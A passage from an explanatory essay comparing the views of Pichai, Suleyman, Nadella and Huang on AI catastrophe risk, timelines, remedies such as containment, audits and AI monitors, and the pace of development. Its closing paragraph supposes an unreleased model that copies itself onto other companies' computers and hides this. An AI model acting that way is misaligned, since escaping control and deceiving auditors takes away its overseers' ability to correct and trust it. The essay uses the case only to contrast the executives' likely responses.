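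All of this concerns what an executive believes. An honest executive can still be wrong, particularly one whom a company chose for their optimism.

Executives' motives matter most when they make claims about unreleased models, because only the company has seen the evidence. If Google reports that its AI isn't greatly speeding up its own research, outsiders mostly have to trust it or send in an auditor. Motives matter least for arguments that outsiders can check. Anyone can work out whether Huang's millions of monitors would share a weakness, or whether Pichai's argument holds if people see only half the danger, without considering either man's financial interests.

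Huang's charge of "ulterior reasons" also applies to Huang. If a financial interest were enough to dismiss Amodei's warnings, it would also be enough to dismiss Nvidia's reassurance, since Hong notes that Nvidia is the most valuable company in the world partly because of demand for AI. These interests make both men's statements less useful, but they don't imply that the truth lies halfway between the two positions.

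### Whether the executives agree with one another

Pichai, Suleyman, Nadella and Huang all want to keep building AI and think people can make it safe enough, but they disagree on most other important questions.

| Question | Pichai | Suleyman | Nadella | Huang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is catastrophe? | Quite likely if people don't respond, but he expects them to | Gives no figure; nobody has shown him how to make an unlimited superintelligence safe | Gives no figure; "a world of hurt" if alignment fails | No chance of the world ending in 2030 |
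| How soon could the danger come? | AGI in three to ten years | Already nervous about AI that improves AI | Companies should assume now that their models are compromised | "God AI" is only for the very distant future |
| What is the remedy? | People and governments working together | Systems with limited powers that stay under human control | Outside controls, audits and several competing models | Better engineering, AI monitors and existing laws |
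| How fast should development go? | Fast, but without a race near AGI | Fast, within safety limits that labs coordinate | At a deliberate pace | As fast as is safe, which he thinks is very fast |

Pichai and Huang contradict each other most directly, although both signed the White House accord. Pichai expects people to avert the danger because they are frightened of it, while Huang thinks that frightening them is irresponsible. Huang is therefore discouraging the reaction that Pichai is counting on to keep people safe, because he thinks it does more harm than good.

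Suleyman and Huang would also find it hard to follow each other's advice. The containment Suleyman advocates doesn't work for an open model that people have already downloaded. Microsoft nevertheless signed Huang's letter in support of open models in July 2026. It could support both containment and open models by keeping only its most dangerous models closed, but it would then need a rule for deciding which those are.

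Even the two Microsoft executives have different priorities. Suleyman is mainly concerned with what laboratories should refuse to build, and Nadella with what customers should do about models that already exist. A careful company would follow both men's advice, but Nadella's would still be useful if every laboratory ignored Suleyman's.

These four men therefore don't quite share a worldview, since they have very different beliefs about the danger, but they all conclude that their companies should carry on. They may have started from that conclusion and found reasons for it afterward. But they may also have reached it sincerely, since people often make the same practical decision for different reasons, and many AI researchers with much less money at stake also expect more good than harm.

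The differences would matter in an emergency. Suppose an auditor found that an unreleased model could copy itself onto other companies' computers and had tried to hide this. Going by their own statements, Pichai would consult people outside the company, Nadella would tell customers to shut the model off and switch to another, and Huang would hold back the product until engineers had fixed it. Only Suleyman has clearly said he would stop building it.
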